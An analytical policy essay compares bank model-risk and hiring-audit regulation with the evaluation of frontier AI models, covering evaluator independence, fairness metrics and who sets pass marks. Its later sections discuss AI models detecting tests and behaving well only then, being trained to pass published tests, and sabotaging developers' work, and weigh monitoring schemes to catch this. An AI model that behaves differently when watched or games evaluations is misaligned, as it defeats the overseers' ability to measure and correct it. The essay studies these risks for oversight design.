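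A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October was weaker on several of these points. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

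One argument against licensing evaluators is that few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and a slow licensing process could exclude some of them while the models keep improving. Without licences, though, a company can look for a lenient evaluator. Licensing would help with this only if the licensing body could recognise a bad evaluation, which takes much the same scarce expertise. A simpler protection might be to have someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator.

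The courtroom test drew stronger objections. Calvin argued that it would set an enormously high bar for the government. After a review like METR's in October, officials would have evidence that a company couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, but that is far from proof of an imminent catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

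Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the debate about auditors starts in the wrong place, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. If Cotra is right, even a licensed auditor with full access and legal authority would have to rely on personal judgement. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment mostly removed such evidence.

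## What was gained and lost, and what carries over to frontier AI

Developers of frontier models have followed the banks in one important respect: for the most part, they set their own standard of success.

| Case | Who wrote it | Who sets the standard of success | What it measures | Who judges | What the public sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas, Singapore | Financial firms and their advisers, convened by MAS | The system's owner | Gaps between groups, with written answers on the rest | An assessor, possibly from the same firm | Methods, software and worked examples | Nothing directly |
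| MindForge handbook, Singapore | Financial firms, suppliers and consultants, led by MAS | The firm | Mostly whether controls exist | The firm, and in time MAS examiners | The handbook and four firms' case studies | Nothing directly, but weak practice may worsen MAS's view of the firm |
| SS1/23, United Kingdom | The PRA | The bank | Whether a model is sound and performs well | Validators at the bank, then the PRA | Nothing about individual models | Supervisory pressure |
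| Guideline E-23, Canada | OSFI, after talks with firms | The firm | Much the same as in Britain | Reviewers inside or outside the firm, then OSFI | Nothing about individual models | Supervisory pressure, from May 2027 |
| Control catalogue, United States | An industry institute and more than 100 financial firms | The firm | Mostly whether controls exist | The firm, and sometimes examiners | The catalogue | Nothing directly |
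| Frontier safety frameworks | Each developer | The developer, though the EU can disagree | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | The developer and outsiders it invites | Reports, some with redactions | Mostly criticism, with fines possible under some laws |

Firms also set the standard in Britain and Canada, where supervisors wrote the guidance and no consortium produced a toolkit. Consortia therefore can't be the main reason that firms decide the contested questions. The supervisors had left those questions open, and the consortia added detail but mostly didn't settle them.

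Critics can object that firms now decide contested values for themselves, measure whatever is easiest, assess one system at a time and keep the results private. It is harder to show that another arrangement would do better, and the best evidence on that question comes from outside these cases.

### Black's seven paradoxes

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) described many of these problems long before supervisors wrote principles for AI. The paper studied the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator that preceded the FCA and the PRA. Trade associations, consultants and others helped to work out what the FSA's principles meant, an arrangement that Black, a legal scholar, calls "polycentric". Veritas and MindForge fit the description well.

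Black's seven paradoxes all have parallels in the AI cases:

- **Interpretation.** A general principle can acquire a precise meaning that appears nowhere in the text. London's junior stock market had no written minimum for the share of a company on sale to the public, but insiders knew that the exchange wanted at least 10%. The 80 in the Veritas sample code could become a rule in the same way.
- **Communication.** Principles are easy to read, but the FSA explained its own in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff combed through them for hints.
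- **Compliance.** Firms that may comply in different ways often end up doing much the same thing, because they don't know what the regulator will accept and they hire the same consultants. Suppliers who sell MindForge "compliance" push firms in this direction.
- **Enforcement.** A regulator that never enforces its principles loses credibility, but one that punishes every lapse drives firms to demand detailed rules.
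- **Internal management.** Principles give compliance staff more to decide, which can strengthen a good department and overload a weak one. A small American bank with 126 control objectives to consider is at risk of the second.
- **Ethics.** Principles should encourage firms to do the right thing. But a firm also has to estimate the chance that the regulator will disagree with it, and non-compliance then becomes one more risk to price.
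- **Trust.** Principles can build trust between regulators and firms, but they need trust to work in the first place. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, traces the approach's fall in financial regulation and the lessons of the financial crisis.

Black doesn't think detailed rules avoid these problems. Broad principles can also catch conduct that nobody foresaw. Traders at Citigroup sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No specific rule forbade this, but the FSA fined the bank £4 million for breaching two general principles and made it give up its £9.96 million profit.

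Precise rules, though, help compliance officers say no, because colleagues can always argue about what a principle means.

The FSA could also give a trade body's guidance some official weight without turning it into a rule, by confirming it as a "shield" but not a "sword". A firm could cite the guidance in its defence, but the FSA wouldn't hold a departure from it against the firm. MAS could do the same for the MindForge handbook, which would address some Asian firms' fear that an optional template would become compulsory.

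### Who decides what is fair

New York City settled more of the question by law. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software every year for differences by race and sex, and the employer must publish a summary. The law also sets the formula, the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest selection rate.

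So an employer, unlike an owner under Veritas, can't choose its own fairness objective. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible one and still use the software under this law. Employers also decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

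For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, while others may have had no such software or concluded that theirs was exempt. Outsiders could not tell which was the case, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

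The city had prescribed the metric but left employers the more important choice of whether to measure anything. A bank would find it harder to exempt itself because its examiner can ask for a list of its models.

Even the formula left room for interpretation. By definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the 116 audits it collected, generally because auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently. Principles leave firms to decide contested values, but setting a metric only moves the decision elsewhere unless somebody also sets the scope and the pass mark.

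### What the numbers leave out

The New York audits are good evidence of how little readers can learn from a required number. They don't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped keep the law so narrow. Even for race and sex, 83% of the audits lacked data on some applicants.

Missing data can change the conclusion. Suppose an employer's software selects 100 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group (50%) and 55% of applicants from the group with the highest selection rate. The first group's impact ratio is 50/55, or 0.91. If the software also rejected 60 applicants of unknown race, and all of them belonged to the first group, that group's selection rate would fall to 38% and its impact ratio to 0.70.

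Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. Under extreme worst-case assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were divided between groups in the same way as the known ones, 28% still could have been.

About one in six reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the scores would tend to be similar across groups whatever the software did.

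There is less evidence that measurement crowds out other checks, since nobody knows what employers would have examined without the law, but the way companies used their results suggests that it might. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Such claims could easily lead readers to conclude that nothing else needed checking.

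### Systems that pass one at a time

Several systems can each pass a reasonable fairness test and still produce an unfair result together. Suppose a bank's marketing model selects foreign nationals at 90% of the rate for citizens. Its credit model then approves those who apply at 90% of the citizens' rate, and its fraud check clears those approved at 90% of the citizens' rate. Each model passes the four-fifths test, which requires a ratio of at least 80%. If the same share of each group applies after a marketing call, a foreign national's overall chance of getting a loan this way is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of a citizen's, which fails the same test.

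New York's auditors faced a version of this problem, because employers often use several tools and human judgement to fill one job. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so an employer could rely on an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

In their September 2026 paper, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit models that give applicants lower scores when there is little data about them. One of two equally creditworthy groups of applicants had short credit histories, and the estimates for that group were about twice as noisy (0.65 against 0.30). Over 400 steps, the models became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. No model failed its own check, but the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 percentage points to 41, on average across 20 runs.

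The researchers then added a monitor for the overall gap. When the gap exceeded 5 points, the monitor restricted some of the models and applied a correction proportional to the excess, which held the gap at about 5.2 points. But the simulated monitor measured the gap perfectly and acted without delay, and the simulation didn't estimate what these interventions would cost a bank. The researchers say their numbers won't transfer to real lending.

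The simulation is also weaker evidence against assessing single systems than it appears. The check on each model tested only whether it treated applicants with the same cautious score alike. Anyone who compared approval rates by group, as Part C of the Veritas questionnaire requires, would probably have found the gap by looking at one model. So the gap was missed at least as much because of the weak check as because of the focus on single systems. The marketing, credit and fraud example is more troubling because each of those models passes a check on its outcomes.

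### What publication achieved

New York's employers often made their results hard to find. The city kept no central collection of reports, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Employers had a financial reason to withhold results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

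Still, some employers published unflattering results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, and the two findings are compatible. If each ratio has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios has about a 56% chance of containing at least one that does.

Publication also let outsiders find problems that the responsible agency had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by New York's state comptroller. The city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

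Nobody outside a bank can check its fairness assessments in this way. Of the four complaints, the one about private results has the best evidence, and a regulator could address it without first settling what fairness means.

### How well the gains hold up

A shared vocabulary is probably the clearest gain. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues credit SR 11-7 with common terms that made model risk easier to assess and compare across institutions. The New York researchers had no such common terms and had to convert reports in many formats into one dataset, partly by hand.

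Firms that use the same terms can still reach different answers, though. The models that large banks use to calculate their capital follow standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors. For the Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), 15 international banks assessed hypothetical trading portfolios and came up with different figures for the same positions. In a second round, the Committee found that the differences were typically larger for more complex positions.

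The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reported "considerable variation" for loans too, using data from more than 100 major banks. Some of this could be because banks hold different loans, so the identical portfolios are better evidence that the models produced different results. The Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) continued the investigation with data from 35 banks.

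Such differences involve a lot of money. If a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and its model assigns a 40% risk weight to €1 billion of loans, it needs €32 million of capital for them. With a 60% risk weight, it needs €48 million.

These banks had years of loss records and a much better-defined task than measuring fairness. Even so, supervisors could compare their results only because every bank was calculating the same quantity. The comparison used hypothetical portfolios, so it shows how far results could differ but doesn't measure the differences on banks' real holdings.

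Lower cost is plausible but unproven, since none of the consortia appears to have published figures. Black's evidence suggests that costs can rise instead. When the FSA asked firms to show that they treated customers fairly, some reportedly entered an "arms race" to buy the latest and most expensive compliance models. In New York, several employers that used the same vendor's tools appear to have posted results from the same analysis. This presumably saved them money, but it made it harder to tell how each employer's own applicants had fared.

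Shared code helps with simple errors. Some New York audits reported selection rates that didn't match the applicant numbers in the same table, a mistake that standard software would prevent. Version 2.0 of the Veritas Toolkit had mistakes in three of its own formulas, but the developers could correct them for all users in one release. But the developers can't stop an analyst from loading random scores.

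Supervisors also learn from working with firms. The FSA used what it saw across the industry to publish examples of good and poor practice, as the FCA does now. New York's agency had much less opportunity to learn because it waited for complaints and had no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to the comptroller, it also neglected available help, including its own enforcement workbook and the city's technology office. But supervisors won't learn much about the people a model rejects from close contact with firms.

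### Frontier developers as test-writers

Frontier developers, like banks, help write the tests they take, and outsiders can examine only what the developers let them see. A legal duty to have an audit doesn't solve this problem, as New York City's rules show. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules left auditors to work out how to get access to employers' software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease the software, so typically neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's training data.

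Frontier evaluators deal directly with the developer but still depend on it for information. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from a document that the company supplied. As in New York, evaluators therefore need a right to see data as well as formal independence. Someone competent also has to read their reports, because otherwise a regulator may find only one problem where there are 17.

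### Where frontier AI differs from finance

Far fewer companies develop frontier models, so a weak test that suits two or three of them could easily become the norm. The small number also means that a regulator with a modest staff could examine every leading developer closely, which it could not do for every employer in New York.

No frontier AI regulator yet has the powers of a bank supervisor. The European Commission comes closest, but it has no comparable record of routine examination. In the Citigroup case, two vague principles were enough because the FSA could investigate and fine the bank. Regulators have much less power to enforce a frontier developer's promise to keep risk "acceptable".

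The harms also fall on different people. A bank with an inaccurate credit model loses money on its own loans, but if a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer. Under MAS's test of whether incentives align, principles alone are therefore poorly suited to dangerous abilities. The incentives still partly align, since a developer would also suffer from a disaster or from a model that sabotaged the developer's own work.

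Risk measurement is less settled for frontier AI than for banking, where models already disagree. A bank that predicts 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default expects about 300 defaults and can compare this with the actual number. Suppose an AI developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year. If that is right, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99%. If the real chance is ten times higher, the probability is still about 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help to tell the two estimates apart.

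Finally, a frontier model, unlike a credit model, might detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but it detects 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests, and they have about a 13% chance of seeing none in 200 tests. If the model never detected a test, that chance would be almost zero. Running more tests would help in this case, but not if the model detected all of them.

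For this reason, finance's practice of monitoring models in use may carry over better than its validation before launch. In a second simulation, De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared a monitor that counted forbidden actions with one that looked for any change in the overall pattern of decisions. The first gave a median warning of 12 steps before a violation, and the second gave 65. The researchers had designed the simulated behaviour to shift among permitted actions first, so this shows only that the second kind of monitor can help when trouble develops in that order. Neither monitor would give much warning if a model behaved normally until it did something catastrophic.

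### Should developers write evaluations together?

Developers know more than almost anyone about drawing out a model's abilities, and a less skilled outsider may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. A consortium of developers could agree on a common method for drawing out these abilities, so that different companies' scores would be comparable. Because its members compete, they would also have a reason to expose one another's shortcuts. Without shared methods, each company has to work out its own, as British banks did under SS1/23, with inconsistent results.

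Regulators have relied on an industry text before. The FSA cut its own money-laundering rules to two pages and relied instead on guidance from an industry steering group. But that guidance supplemented legal duties that the industry hadn't written.

The first objection to having a consortium of AI companies write the tests for frontier models is that its members have an interest in tests they can pass, and the people a missed danger would hurt aren't members. Financial consortia let each firm set its own standard of success, and companies competing to release frontier models have little reason to be stricter with themselves. Developers can also train models to pass a published test. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work for a bank, warn that an institution can adopt the outward signs of good governance without the substance.

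Shared tests can also have shared blind spots. Suppose each test has a 60% chance of detecting a particular danger. If five companies test similar models with independent tests, the chance that at least one detects it is about 99%, but if they all use the same test, it could stay at 60%. The difference would be smaller in practice because real tests overlap. Black's compliance paradox suggests that firms tend towards uniformity even when nobody requires it.

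These objections apply much more to thresholds and verdicts than to methods. Developers could reasonably write the software, reporting formats and test instructions, with outsiders free to criticise them. A public body should set the level at which a result counts as dangerous, keep some of its own tests secret, and make each company state in advance which result would stop a release. Where possible, the level should be a number, because a safety team that wants to delay a launch can argue more easily from a number than from a phrase such as "significant help". Some numbers will turn out to be wrong, and some dangers will have no test, so the body would also need a broad principle and the power to enforce it.

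The public body could adapt the Basel exercise to test how well evaluators find flaws. It could give several teams, some from developers and some independent, the same model with a flaw planted in it, and compare their reports. If only one team in five found the flaw, a "low risk" rating would deserve less weight. Developers may refuse to let rivals' evaluators test their best models, and then the exercise would have to use an open model. Teams that did well on it could still miss flaws in a more capable one.
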